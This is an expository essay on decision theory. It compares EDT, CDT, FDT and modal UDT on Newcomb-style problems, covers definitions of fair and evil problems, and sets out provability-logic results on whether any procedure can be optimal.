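On heads everyone says "Up". On tails, if the forecaster expected her to say "Up", then "Up" is worth 34 on average and "Down" is worth 22. If he expected "Down", "Up" gives her 40 and "Down" gives her 44. An EDT agent compares the payoffs when his forecast is right, 34 for "Up" and 44 for "Down", and says "Down". A follower of Gallow's theory says "Up", because "Up" creates 12 (34 − 22) when he expects it, while "Down" creates only 4 (44 − 40) when he expects that.

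The EDT agent gets 40 on heads and 44 on tails, an average of 42. The follower of Gallow's theory always says "Up", so the predictor always guesses at random, and she averages 127. Most of the difference comes from the 400, which the EDT agent almost never gets because her "Up" reveals that the coin landed heads. Ahmed's objection to Wells does not apply here because, when the coin lands tails, both agents have the same beliefs about what they would have said on heads and what the predictor expected of them in that case.

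Weatherson objects that riches support one theory in one problem and its rival in another. He therefore rejects the inference from "foreseeably better on average" to "rational", at least when a defender of EDT makes it. He doesn't offer this example as a reason to adopt Gallow's theory, whose followers still do worse than EDT agents in Newcomb's problem. Not every causal decision theorist says "Up" on tails, either. Some agree with EDT in cases of this kind, some allow either word, and others make the answer depend on what the agent initially expects to do.

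Even the CDT agent's win in this game is partly an accident. Replacing the 400 with another positive number doesn't change what either agent says, but if the number is below 60, the EDT agent ends up richer. So the ranking of the theories depends on a payoff for heads, although they disagree only about what to say on tails. Weatherson thinks the argument from riches is about which theory a person would have been best off adopting at the outset. Preston Greene thinks we should test theories rather than single acts in any case, but EDT and CDT agents choose by looking ahead, so a defender of either theory can't easily use that standard. Weatherson leaves open whether defenders of theories like FDT, whose agents don't choose in this forward-looking way, may use it.

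## Problems that reward the choice and problems that reward the procedure

A payer offers an agent two options, X and Y. He will give her $10 if she picks X because it comes first in the alphabet. She gets nothing if she picks Y, or if she picks X for any other reason, such as wanting the $10. An agent who follows *alphabetical decision theory*, which says to take whichever option comes first in the alphabet, gets $10. Agents who follow CDT, EDT or FDT choose by comparing expected payoffs, so they get nothing whichever option they take.

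Alphabetizers foreseeably end up richer in this problem, just as one-boxers do in Newcomb's problem, but nobody thinks this is a reason to choose alphabetically. Anyone who uses the argument from riches therefore has to explain why it supports one-boxing but not choosing alphabetically.

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) describes an agent choosing between box A, which contains $1,000, and box B, which contains $2,000. A superintelligence that can read her thoughts will kill her daughter unless she chooses by alphabetical order. If she takes box A because she has worked out that this would save her daughter, the superintelligence will see that she weighed consequences and kill the girl anyway. Yudkowsky thinks that if she could rewrite her own decision rule, she should add an exception in advance that makes her take the alphabetically first box on that one occasion without calculating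 anything. He doesn't think this shows that weighing consequences is a bad way to choose, because the superintelligence is simply prejudiced in favour of a different way.

We can write a problem like this against any theory. Suppose one payer gives $1,000,000 to everyone who follows theory S and nothing to everyone who follows theory T, regardless of what they choose, and another payer does the reverse. Followers of S earn more from the first payer and followers of T earn more from the second, so neither theory is best in both problems. A payer can exclude the followers of any third theory too. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this applies to FDT, and conclude that no theory can outperform all others in every setting. So we can call a theory optimal only over a specified set of problems.

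### What the payoff may depend on

In the simplest problems, the only thing about the agent that affects the payoff is her act. If a payer gives $10 for X and nothing for Y, he only needs to know which one she picked. Yudkowsky calls a problem *action-determined* if the rules that fix the payoff mention no property of the agent except acts she has already performed.

In a *decision-determined* problem, the rules may also mention the agent's *decision-type*, the sort of choice she makes in a decision she faces during the problem. Newcomb's problem uses her decision-type twice, once when the predictor fills the boxes and again when she takes one or both. Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, because we can replace "the act she performed" with "the sort of act she performs there". But Newcomb's problem is not action-determined, because the predictor fills the boxes before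 she has done anything.

Yudkowsky requires the *rules* to mention only decision-types, because a record of past results can mislead. He imagines two vaccines, A and B. B causes a month's sickness in people with one genotype and a day's sickness in people with the other. By coincidence, nobody with the second genotype has ever tried B, so everyone who has taken it was sick for a month, while everyone who has taken A was sick for a week. The outcome seems to depend only on the choice, although it also depends on genes. Conversely, chance can make a decision-determined problem look as if it isn't one. If the predictor puts the million in box B for a random 90% of one-boxers, one-boxers get different amounts, but the problem is still decision-determined because every one-boxer faces the same odds.

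The transparent version of Newcomb's problem doesn't quite fit this definition. Yudkowsky's definition allows the rules to mention only decisions that the agent is certain to face. In the transparent version, the predictor acts on what the agent would do *if she saw both boxes full*. An agent who would take both boxes usually finds box B empty, in which case she never makes the choice that cost her the million. Her payoff thus depends partly on choices in her policy that she never carries out.

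Beyond this, the payoff may depend on the agent's code, meaning the procedure that produces her choices. The alphabetical payer is an example.

A fair problem is one in which the payoff depends on the agent's behaviour only, where behaviour includes what she would do in situations that may not arise. If two agents would make the same choices in every situation the problem refers to, they get the same payoff, or the same chances of each payoff if luck is involved. It doesn't matter how either of them reached those choices. (The formal version of this condition is called extensionality.)

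Yudkowsky and Soares add two conditions when they describe fair problems informally. The agent's beliefs must be accurate, and the outcome must depend only on her behaviour "in the dilemma at hand". The second condition excludes a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to people she expects would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The mind reader rewards behaviour in a different problem, where the agent had no reason to expect this payment to depend on her choice.

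By this standard, Newcomb's problem is fair only if we specify the predictor carefully. Nozick's original version isn't fair because, as Yudkowsky points out, Nozick says in a footnote that the predictor leaves box B empty if he expects the agent to decide by flipping a coin. Someone who takes only box B because of a coin flip therefore does worse than someone who makes the same choice after thinking it over. Yudkowsky avoids this by assuming that the predictor is equally reliable about all agents, however they decide.

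That assumption is stronger than it looks. Even a predictor who is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers may make nearly all his mistakes about people who reason in an unusual way. A one-boxer who lacks the signs the predictor relies on will then find box B empty, so the payoffs depend on more than what people choose, and the problem isn't fair.

Yudkowsky discusses a case similar to the smoking lesion, in which a gene makes people both chew gum and develop throat abscesses. He says that it isn't decision-determined, because people with the gene do worse than people without it even when they make the same choice. The same is true of the lesion, yet Yudkowsky and Soares cite the smoking lesion as a case where EDT does worse than FDT. The comparison still works if the lesion is equally common among followers of each theory, but that assumption weakens the correlation that was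 supposed to deter the EDT agent from smoking.

### Greene's version

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, reaches a similar restriction by treating decision theories like medicines. A researcher tests a drug by varying it, controlling for everything else and observing who recovers. Greene likewise varies the decision theory and works out how well its followers do on average. His thought experiment assumes that the agent's probabilities match the real chances, so that false beliefs don't affect the result. He says it would be absurd to blame a flu treatment for not curing people who only think they have the flu.

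A test of this kind is *theory-extensional* if its conditions for reward or punishment make no essential reference to the decision theory the agent uses, and *theory-intensional* otherwise. Greene's example of a theory-intensional problem is a demon who kills everyone who uses CDT. He argues that these deaths don't count against CDT, just as a flu treatment isn't shown to be ineffective if a placebo outperforms it only because someone poisoned all the patients who received the treatment.

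In Newcomb's problem, changing an agent's theory from CDT to EDT changes the forecast and so the payoff. But the theory isn't essential to the predictor's rule, which we can describe completely as paying for a forecast of one-boxing. It is essential to the demon's rule, which we can't describe without mentioning a theory.

Greene's condition mentions theories, whereas Yudkowsky's mentions every property of the agent apart from her decision-type, so a problem can meet the first and fail the second. Suppose a payer gives $10 for X and nothing for Y, and charges a dollar for each minute the agent spends thinking. Two agents who both choose X may leave with different amounts, so the problem isn't fair in the sense defined above. But it meets Greene's condition, because the charge doesn't depend on which theory the agent follows, and equally quick CDT and EDT agents pay the same. Greene deals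 with limits on thinking separately. In *idealized* decision theory, we remove them like any other confounding factor. In *non-idealized* decision theory, we fix the agent's abilities and the time available, and see which theory does best. A charge for thinking presumably belongs in the non-idealized kind.

| Problem | Action-determined | Decision-determined | Fair | Theory-extensional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
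| $10 for X, nothing for Y | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Newcomb's problem, equally reliable predictor | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transparent Newcomb, equally reliable predictor | No | Not strictly | Yes | Yes |
| $10 for choosing X alphabetically | No | No | No | No |
| Demon who kills users of CDT | No | No | No | No |
| Payer who charges for thinking time | No | No | No | Yes |

### Does Newcomb's predictor reward irrationality?

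The table bears on the old reply that the predictor rewards people for being irrational. Greene says this is false, taken literally. The predictor puts the million in the box because he expects one-boxing. Lewis's story of a predictor who tries to reward irrationality as such shows how different that problem would be. Greene reads Gibbard, Harper and Lewis as making a weaker claim, that the predictor rewards people for a predicted choice that happens to be irrational. In his view, a defender of two-boxing should accept that rational agents end up worse off, without softening this by saying the predictor is against them.

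The difference shows in a case Yudkowsky describes, where the predictor hates the followers of some theory Q, which recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. He leaves box B empty for every follower of Q and fills it for everyone else. All agents should take both boxes here, including the followers of Q, because their choice neither affects nor predicts what is in box B. The followers of Q leave with $1,000, and no choice would have brought them more. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, anyone who predictably takes only box B gets the million, including an agent who does so out of habit or because she likes the letter B.

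Yudkowsky and Soares use this distinction to separate Newcomb's problem from the alphabetical one. They say that arguing that agents have no say in which procedure they use is very different from arguing that they have no say in which action they output. They also think alphabetical decision theory is already discredited by its bad answers to almost every other problem, so we can explain its occasional success by saying that the problem rewards irrationality. We could use that explanation against one-boxing only if we already knew that one-boxing is irrational.

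A causal decision theorist will still object that, although she controls what she does, by the time she chooses she can't affect what the predictor expected. A comment on the LessWrong post *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* makes the related complaint that the predictor punishes people who pick the most useful option and, since usefulness is a causal notion, is therefore punishing agents who choose by causal expected value. Greene's distinction answers part of this, because the predictor treats a two-boxer who has never heard of CDT exactly as he treats one who follows it. It doesn't answer the objection that an agent should be judged by what she does, not by what someone else thought she would do.

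Yudkowsky considers a stronger form of this thought, that the purpose of making decisions is to bring about good effects through our actions. On this view, if we let the decision process affect the world in some other way, such as through a predictor, we might as well let a predictor reward people for believing that the sky is green.

He replies with a case from Derek Parfit. A traveller's car breaks down in the desert. The only other driver around will rescue him if she expects a reward once they reach his home. The traveller can't lie convincingly, and he never does what would be worse for him. Paying her once he was home would be worse for him, so he wouldn't do it. The driver can tell, and she leaves him in the desert. In Yudkowsky's version, the rescue costs her $20 in food and petrol and the reward is $100. She is thoroughly selfish and has no interest in rewarding irrationality. She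 cares how the traveller thinks only because it helps her predict whether she will get her $100.

This does show that forecasts of our choices can affect us in ordinary situations, since employers and lenders make such forecasts all the time. But a common problem can still be unfair. Some employers may prefer tall applicants, and a short applicant they turn away has not chosen badly.

The hitchhiker case also fits the definition imperfectly. Yudkowsky admits that some people may blush more readily than others depending on how they reason, and that some look trustworthy because they wrongly believe they are. A real driver responds to these things as well as to whether the traveller will pay. The case is therefore neither action-determined nor strictly decision-determined, and the same is probably true of most real situations in which people judge each other.

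Yudkowsky also goes beyond action-determined problems because, he argues, no agent can outperform a CDT agent on them. He imagines an agent, Gloria, who knows how the payoffs in a decision-determined problem depend on the type of decision an agent makes. She picks the type with the highest expected payoff and acts accordingly. If Newcomb's predictor is right 90% of the time, two-boxers can expect $101,000 and one-boxers $900,000, so she takes one box. Because payoffs depend on decision-types in the same way for everyone, no one can outperform her in decision-determined problems. In action-determined problems she makes the same choices as a CDT agent, so she loses nothing by also considering forecasts.

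Each agent is therefore best in a class of problems defined by what she takes into account. A causal decision theorist could say that Yudkowsky chose his class to suit his conclusion, but he could say the same about hers, and his class contains all of hers and more. The class can't include every problem, because no agent can be best once payoffs may depend on her code. This gives some reason to stop at problems where payoffs depend only on behaviour, but only if we should judge theories by how their followers fare in the widest class where some theory could be best. A causal decision theorist need not accept that standard.

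A two-boxer could agree that Newcomb's problem is fair and still take both boxes. On the standard view of the transparent version, as Schwarz describes it, taking both boxes is rational even though one-boxers usually end up richer. If the problem is fair, she can't blame her smaller reward on a predictor biased against her theory, but it doesn't follow that the richer agent chose better.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT seems to match or beat its rivals in every fair problem they could construct, provided that "fair" can be made precise. They describe one obstacle in a footnote. Suppose someone punishes anyone who takes the same action as a copy of Fiona, their FDT agent. Fiona always loses, while CDT and EDT agents may win. The problem seems to qualify as fair because the punisher looks only at what people do, but intuitively it is rigged against Fiona. Problems built like this are called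 evil. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather compare Fiona's score with what a CDT agent gets when the punisher uses a copy of the CDT agent instead, but they don't know how to make such substitutions in general.

### When the agent can work out the forecast

*Agent Simulates Predictor* has the same boxes and payoffs as Newcomb's problem, but reverses the usual situation by having the agent know the predictor better than he knows her. She follows UDT and has enough computing power to simulate him completely. He doesn't simulate her in detail, but relies on a general understanding of her decision theory and of how much computing power she has.

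She begins by simulating the predictor to work out whether he forecast one-boxing or two-boxing. His forecast is now a fixed fact for her. Whichever he forecast, taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more, so she takes both. The predictor can foresee her choice without following her calculation, because he knows that an agent of her kind, with that much computing power, will treat his forecast as settled. He therefore forecasts two-boxing and leaves box B empty, and she gets $1,000.

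If she had been too slow to simulate him, she would have had to treat his forecast as depending on her decision. She would then have taken one box and got the million, $999,000 more than she got with the extra computing power.

A simple bargaining game has the same structure. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. A person plays against a UDT agent that can simulate her completely. She doesn't know in detail how the agent works, but she knows that it can predict her, so she writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, the best response to 9. She gets $9 and the agent gets $1, even though the agent is the one that can predict its opponent.

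LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor*, an index of forum posts about the problem, lists the original post by cousin_it and a later one in which Chris Leong asks whether the problem is fair. It can be called unfair because the predictor seems to respond to how the agent thinks. He understands agents only up to a certain level of complexity and may mispredict more complex ones, so agents who would make the same choice might get different payoffs.

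But suppose the problem comes up many times, and agents and predictors in later rounds have more computing power and know what happened in all the earlier rounds. A predictor will then learn from experience to predict one-boxing for an agent who keeps taking one box, whatever her code looks like. Her payoff then depends only on her policy, so the problem looks fair.

Both sides may be right, since they are imagining different predictors. The predictors differ in how they treat an agent who simulates them, learns their forecast and then takes only box B regardless. One predictor forecasts that she will take one box, as he would for a slower one-boxer. Anyone who predictably takes one box then gets the million, and the UDT agent misses it only because of her own choice. The other predictor assumes that every agent powerful enough to simulate him will take both boxes. The agent who simulates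 him and takes only box B then finds it empty, while a slower agent who makes the same choice gets a million, so the problem is unfair by the definition above. The usual description of the problem doesn't specify which predictor it involves.

Participants in the forum discussions have proposed remedies along these lines. The agent might do the calculation and ignore the result, or she might notice that long calculations lead to $1,000 and stop early. Early formal versions of UDT could do neither. One contributor had precisely defined several roughly equivalent classes of fair problem for UDT and found that none included Agent Simulates Predictor, although other formal notions of fairness do. Another asked why anyone would want a definition that excluded a problem a better theory might solve. This worry seems reasonable, because if we adjust the definition of fairness whenever our favourite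 theory loses, we will learn very little from the claim that it wins all fair problems.

### Do unfair problems tell us anything?

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* defends excluding unfair problems with an argument from symmetry. For every problem in which someone puts $1,000,000 in a box for CDT agents only, there is a mirror-image problem in which someone does the same for FDT agents. The post also applies this argument to problems that involve deception. In *Newcomb's Revenge*, the agent gets $1,000,000 if a simulation of her, which believes it is facing the ordinary Newcomb problem, takes both boxes. In *Newcomb's Apology*, she gets it if the simulation takes one. In both problems, she can also keep $1,000 whatever the simulation does.

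| Problem | FDT agent gets | CDT agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| A million for CDT agents only | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| A million for FDT agents only | $1,000,000 | $0 |

We could score each theory by weighting its winnings on each problem and adding them up. If Revenge and Apology have the same weight, together they add the same amount to both scores, and so do the two payers with favourites. The whole difference between the scores then comes from Newcomb's problem, which gives FDT the higher score.

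The argument depends on those equal weights, but we can't assume that people meet a mirror-image problem as often as the original just because we can describe one. If many demons killed CDT agents and hardly any killed FDT agents, a person deciding which theory to adopt would be foolish to ignore them. A weighted sum scores theories by how well their followers do across the problems they are likely to meet, so whether the unfair problems cancel out is an empirical question.

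A further difficulty, raised in the discussion below the post, is that we can't always say how well FDT does in a problem until we specify which other problems the agent might be in and how likely they are. Suppose an FDT agent might face either a small Newcomb problem, with prizes of $1 and $1,000, or a version of Revenge, with prizes of $1 million and $1 billion. The result of Revenge depends on what her simulation does in the small Newcomb problem. She can't tell whether she is the agent in the small problem or the simulation in the large one, and she cares equally about both. One-boxing might gain her about $1,000, and two-boxing might gain her $1 billion, so she takes both boxes.

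Some critics of the restriction conclude that we should stop asking which problems are fair and look for the theory with the best trade-offs over the problems that agents will face. One of them argues that a theory can do well on awkward problems without doing worse on others. If one theory does well on problems like Agent Simulates Predictor and another does well on the rest, we could combine them into a theory under which an agent first identifies the kind of problem it faces and then applies whichever of the two does well on it.

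The combination might work when payoffs depend on choices. It can't work in general when they depend on procedures, because the combined theory is a procedure that a payer can single out. If one payer rewards everyone who uses it and another rewards everyone who doesn't, no agent can collect both rewards. An agent also can't earn the alphabetical payer's reward by first calculating that alphabetizing would pay and then alphabetizing, because she would be doing it for the money.

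How much unfair problems matter seems to depend on what we want to know. If we are asking whether CDT gives good advice about choices, a demon who kills people for using it is irrelevant, since he would kill them even if every choice it recommended were perfect. If we are choosing a procedure for someone to use, the demon matters to the extent that they are likely to meet him. They probably won't meet him, but they will constantly face penalties for taking time to think, such as deadlines, fees and tiredness. Rewards for thinking slowly are much rarer, so they don't cancel out these penalties.

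## Whether one procedure can be optimal on every fair problem

No decision theory can be best in every problem if payoffs may depend on the procedure itself. A short argument shows that no theory can even do at least as well as every rival on all the *fair* problems, where only behaviour affects the payoff.

Suppose T is a decision theory that always gives a definite answer. A payer has a left envelope and a right envelope. He works out which one a follower of T would take in this situation, puts $1 in it, and puts $2 in the other. He explains all this to the agent, who then takes one envelope.

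If T's answer is "left", every follower of T gets $1, while someone who always takes the right-hand option gets $2. If T's answer is "right", someone who always goes left gets the $2. Either way, a trivial procedure earns more than T. The problem is still fair, because the money is in the envelopes before the agent arrives and nobody checks who she is or how she thinks.

This is an *evil problem* for T. *Problematic Problems for TDT*, by the LessWrong contributor drnickbone, makes the argument with Newcomb's boxes instead of envelopes. TDT is timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT. Box A contains $1,000. Before the agent arrives, the predictor simulates a TDT agent facing the same problem, and he puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if the simulated agent takes only box B. A real TDT agent knows that she and the simulated agent choose by the same reasoning, so she takes only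 box B and gets $1,000,000. A CDT agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000, and so can anyone else who sees what the simulated agent will do.

The difference can be much larger than $1,000. If box A contains just under $1,000,000, the TDT agent still takes only box B, and her rivals leave with almost twice as much.

### Randomizing

A follower of T could toss a coin to choose between the envelopes. If the payer can't foresee how it lands, she has an even chance of getting the $2 and averages $1.50.

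The payer can respond by working out her probabilities. Suppose he has three envelopes and puts a prize in the one that followers of T are least likely to take, choosing the leftmost if there is a tie. The least likely envelope has a probability of at most a third, so followers of T win at most a third of the time. If they take the envelopes with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, they win 20% of the time. Their best plan is to give each envelope an equal chance. The prize is then in the leftmost envelope, and anyone else who works this out can take it.

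The version in *Problematic Problems for TDT* has ten boxes and a prize of $1,000,000. TDT agents win at most 10% of the time, an average of $100,000, while CDT agents take box 1 and win every time. With more boxes, we can make T's share as small as we like. (In the theory of learning, opponents who respond to a learner's probabilities impose similar limits.)

When followers of T are almost equally likely to take each box, a tiny change in their probabilities moves the whole prize from one box to another. A problem can be evil without such jumps. Suppose the predictor fills box B with a probability equal to the probability, *p*, that a TDT agent takes only box B. TDT agents then average *p* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000. They do best when *p* is 1, which earns them $1,000,000. Box B is then certain to be full, so a two-boxer gets $1,001,000.

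### Near-copies and a coin toss

A discussion below *Problematic Problems for TDT* considers whether a TDT agent could escape by being slightly different from the simulated agent. In its example, two programs, Alice and Bob, are identical except for a code comment that doesn't affect what they do. The predictor announces that he simulated Alice. Alice sees that the simulated program is identical to hers, so she takes one box. Bob sees that the program isn't his and works out that it will take one box, so he takes both.

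This might seem to make Bob too quick to treat a near-copy's choice as independent of his own. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If Alice and Bob each decide that a different comment makes the other's choice independent, they will both defect. One reply is that their positions in the prisoner's dilemma are symmetrical, since each faces a program that differs from their own only in its comment, so they can expect to choose alike. Their positions differ in the boxes problem, because the simulated Alice faces a problem about Alice, while Bob faces a problem about someone else.

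Even if this reply works, it doesn't help Bob in every version of the problem. The predictor can simulate Bob instead, and then Alice will take both boxes and leave with more than Bob. The predictor can also reveal only that the simulated agent follows TDT, without showing its code. Bob then can't rule out that he is the simulated agent, so he has to take one box.

Another variant treats two theories evenly. The predictor tosses a fair coin to decide whether to simulate a CDT agent or a TDT agent, and he fills box B if the simulated agent takes one box. Here are the average payoffs for a follower of either theory:

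| | The other theory's followers take one box | The other theory's followers take both |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| She takes both boxes | $501,000 | $1,000 |

CDT agents take both boxes and average $501,000, while TDT agents take one and average $500,000. But TDT agents wouldn't gain by copying CDT, because both groups would then get $1,000. And if CDT's followers had been one-boxers, they would have averaged $1,000,000. A commenter calls CDT's choice a mistake that happens to cost its followers less than it costs TDT's. A causal decision theorist will deny that it is a mistake, since her act has no effect on the simulation. Still, the table shows that doing better than everyone else is different from doing as well as you can, although a contest between theories can confuse the two.

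### The argument as a theorem

The envelope argument does not address a possible circularity. The payer fills the envelopes according to T's answer, which may itself depend on what the envelopes contain. If the payer and the agent each try to predict the other by simulation, neither will finish.

Benja Fallenstein removed this difficulty by restating the argument in *provability logic*, a logic for reasoning about what a formal system can prove. The system here is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. We write □S for "PA proves S". We can code sentences and proofs as numbers, so □S is itself a statement about numbers, and PA can reason about it. The argument assumes that PA proves only true statements.

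Agents and problems become sentences in this logic, along lines set out in a comment below *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*:

- An *agent* is a list of sentences, one for each action, such as "the agent takes action 1" and "the agent takes action 2". It must be provable that exactly one of them is true.
- A *universe* is a similar list with one sentence for each outcome, numbered from best to worst.
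- A *decision problem*, P, is a universe with a blank where the agent goes.
- A *decision theory*, T, is an agent with a blank where the universe goes, and this blank may occur only inside a □.

Under the restriction on decision theories, a problem can run the agent, but the agent can only prove things about the problem, so the two can't simulate each other in an endless loop.

The simplest agent in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* acts if PA proves "if I act, the good outcome occurs", and otherwise does nothing. Suppose the good outcome occurs exactly when she does nothing. If she acted, PA would have proved that sentence, and it would be false because the good outcome would not occur. PA doesn't prove falsehoods, so she does nothing and the good outcome occurs, even though she never runs the problem and nothing she does causes anything in the ordinary sense.

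A theorem guarantees that T always has a definite answer. For any theory T and problem P, there is an agent A for which PA proves

> A ↔ T(P(A))

The sign ↔ means that the two sides are both true or both false, so the formula means that A does what T recommends in the universe produced by putting A into P. An A that satisfies the formula is called a *fixed point*. Any two fixed points are provably equivalent, so we can speak of *the* action T takes in P.

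Fallenstein's condition for fairness, *extensionality*, is

> (*a* ↔ *b*) → (P(*a*) ↔ P(*b*))

A problem is *provably extensional* if provability logic proves that agents *a* and *b* get the same outcome whenever they take the same action. The proof is easy when the blank for the agent occurs only outside the boxes, because the problem then depends only on the agent's action.

A problem can fail the condition if its payoffs depend on what PA can prove about the agent. Suppose Ann always acts, and Connie acts if and only if PA is consistent. PA is consistent, so both act. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't prove its own consistency, so it proves that Ann acts but not that Connie does. A payer who rewards only agents that PA can prove will act therefore pays Ann and not Connie, although both act.

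To build T's evil problem, write *a* for the action of whoever faces the problem and *b* for the action we will compare it with. The best outcome, F₁, occurs if the two actions differ, and the second-best, F₂, occurs if they agree:

> F₁(*a*, *b*) = ¬(*a* ↔ *b*)
>
> F₂(*a*, *b*) = (*a* ↔ *b*)

(The sign ¬ means "not". Any worse outcomes never occur.) The construction then has three steps.

1. Put the same unknown action B in both places, and use the fixed-point theorem to find a B for which B ↔ T(F(B, B)). This is what T does when it is compared with itself.
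2. Keep this B as the standard of comparison, but leave the place for the actual agent blank. The evil problem is P(*a*) = F(*a*, B).
3. Check what T does in this problem. Since P(B) is the same as F(B, B), step 1 already tells us that B ↔ T(P(B)). That is the equation for T's action in P, and it has only one solution, so T's action is B.

T therefore takes the same action as the standard and gets the second-best outcome, while an agent that always takes some other action gets the best outcome. The problem is provably extensional because the blank for the agent occurs outside the boxes. So no theory of this kind is optimal on every fair problem.

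### A version of UDT for each fair problem

Fallenstein also proved a positive result, about Vladimir Slepnev's *modal UDT*. This version of UDT starts with the best outcome and goes through the actions in order, looking for a proof of "if I take this action, I get this outcome". If it finds one, it takes that action. If not, it moves on to the second-best outcome, and so on down the list. If it never finds a proof, it takes action 1. (No real computer could do all this, because it could never be sure that a proof it hadn't yet found didn't exist. The model gives the agent an oracle that can tell.)

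We can let the agent look for proofs in PA plus further axioms, as long as those axioms are true. For every provably fair problem, some finite set of true axioms makes modal UDT optimal on that problem.

The proof uses the fact that a fair problem has a fixed payoff table. Everyone who takes the same action gets the same outcome, even if it is hard to work out the outcomes from the problem's description. So we add the table as an axiom. Suppose action 3 is the first action in the list that leads to the best available outcome. By the table, an agent who always takes action 3 gets this outcome, and because the problem is fair, anyone else who takes action 3 gets it too. The agent can therefore prove "if I take action 3, I get the best available outcome", and it will take action 3 unless it stops earlier.

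It can't stop earlier, because it would first have to find a proof that another action leads to a better outcome, or that an earlier action leads to an equally good one. It would then take that action and, since its axioms are true, get that outcome, which contradicts the table.

This argument also shows why trivially true statements don't mislead an agent that acts on proofs of this form. If the agent doesn't take an action, "if I take it, I get a fortune" is true simply because the agent doesn't take it. But an agent that finds a proof of that statement takes the action, so the statement is no longer trivial and the fortune has to be real.

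According to a comment below *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, a strong enough statement of consistency can replace the special axiom for each problem. These statements form a sequence. The first is "PA doesn't prove a contradiction", the second is "PA doesn't prove that PA is inconsistent", and each later one adds another layer. All of them are true, and each is stronger than the one before.

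In the two-action evil problem for plain modal UDT, for example, plain UDT takes action 1, so action 2 leads to the best outcome. PA alone cannot prove that plain UDT takes action 1, but PA together with the statement on the second rung can. A version of UDT that uses this larger system therefore takes action 2 and gets the best outcome. But this version has its own evil problem, which would require yet another version.

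So the two theorems are compatible. For any finite list of provably fair problems, we can choose a rung high enough that a single agent is optimal on the whole list, but no rung is high enough for every fair problem.

That result is much better than the impossibility theorem alone might suggest, but it leaves out most of what makes decisions hard. We have to know the problem when we choose the axioms. The agent searches through infinitely many proofs without using any resources. It also ranks outcomes without weighing probabilities, though a comment on *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* suggests that we could treat expected values as the outcomes.

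### Where modal UDT still does badly

The positive result applies only to problems that are *provably* fair. A later example shows why this matters. An agent can play safe and get $5, or be bold. If she is bold, she gets $10, unless PA proves that she won't be bold, in which case she gets nothing. (The dollar figures are only for illustration, as the argument needs only the ranking.)

Every bold agent gets $10, because PA proves only truths and so never proves that a bold agent won't be bold. Being bold is therefore clearly better than playing safe, but modal UDT plays safe.

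The proof uses Löb's theorem, by which PA proves S if it proves "if S is provable, then S is true". Let S be the statement "if UDT is bold, PA proves that UDT isn't bold".

1. Suppose PA proves S. By the rules of the problem, PA can then prove that being bold gets UDT nothing.
2. PA also proves that playing safe gets $5, so UDT never looks below $5. It will therefore be bold only if PA proves that being bold gets it $10 or $5.
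3. If UDT is bold, then, PA has proved that being bold leads to two different outcomes. It follows that PA proves UDT isn't bold.
4. So if PA proves S, then S is true. PA can follow this reasoning, and so, by Löb's theorem, it proves S.

Since PA proves only truths, S is true. If UDT were bold, PA would prove a falsehood, so UDT plays safe and gets $5.

This example is worrying because the agent has no sign that anything is wrong. It has proofs that being bold gets it nothing and that playing safe gets it $5, so it plays safe. The problem is in fact fair, because everyone who is bold gets $10 and everyone who plays safe gets $5. But PA can't prove that the problem is fair, since PA can't rule out that it proves falsehoods, so the positive result doesn't apply. An analogous counterexample for a version of UDT with stronger axioms would have to refer to the stronger system.

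There is also a pair of problems on which no modal theory can win both prizes. In the first, the agent wins a prize if PA proves that she goes left, and in the second, she wins a prize if PA proves that she goes right. An agent can win the first prize by always going left, or the second by always going right.

To see why, suppose PA were inconsistent. It would then prove everything, so every statement of the form □S would be true. A modal theory's choice depends on its problem only through such statements, so it would do the same thing with both payers. This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves "if PA is inconsistent, the theory does the same thing with both payers". The theory wins both prizes only if PA also proves that it goes left with one payer and right with the other. PA would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

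Unlike an evil problem, this pair doesn't depend on which theory we start with. But we may learn more from it about modal theories than about decisions. A program that could recognize the two payers from the wording of the problem could go left with one and right with the other, but a modal theory can use only what PA can prove.

### Telling the agent what a rival would do

If no theory can beat every rival, perhaps we should adopt a weaker standard. A participant in the discussion of these results proposed that a UDT agent who is told what a rival chooses in a fair problem should do at least as well as the rival. The participant reasoned that the rival in an evil problem wins only by computing more. To choose well, a CDT agent has to work out what UDT does, so she has to think for longer than the UDT agent, and it is not surprising that longer thinking sometimes leads to a better result.

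*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a version of this, which it credits to a commenter called Paul. Suppose modal UDT's axioms are true and prove both which action the rival takes and which outcome the rival gets. Because the problem is fair, modal UDT can prove "if I take that action, I get that outcome". It looks for the best outcomes first, so it either takes the rival's action or finds one with an outcome at least as good.

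This theorem assumes that the axioms prove the rival's outcome, while the original proposal mentioned only the rival's choice, and the difference matters. Suppose we tell a UDT agent that the CDT agent takes both boxes. The predictor has simulated a UDT agent who was told the same thing, and he filled box B if the simulated agent took one box. The real UDT agent reasons that her choice matches the simulated one, so she takes one box and gets $1,000,000. The CDT agent gets $1,001,000. The person who proposed the standard also noticed this problem.

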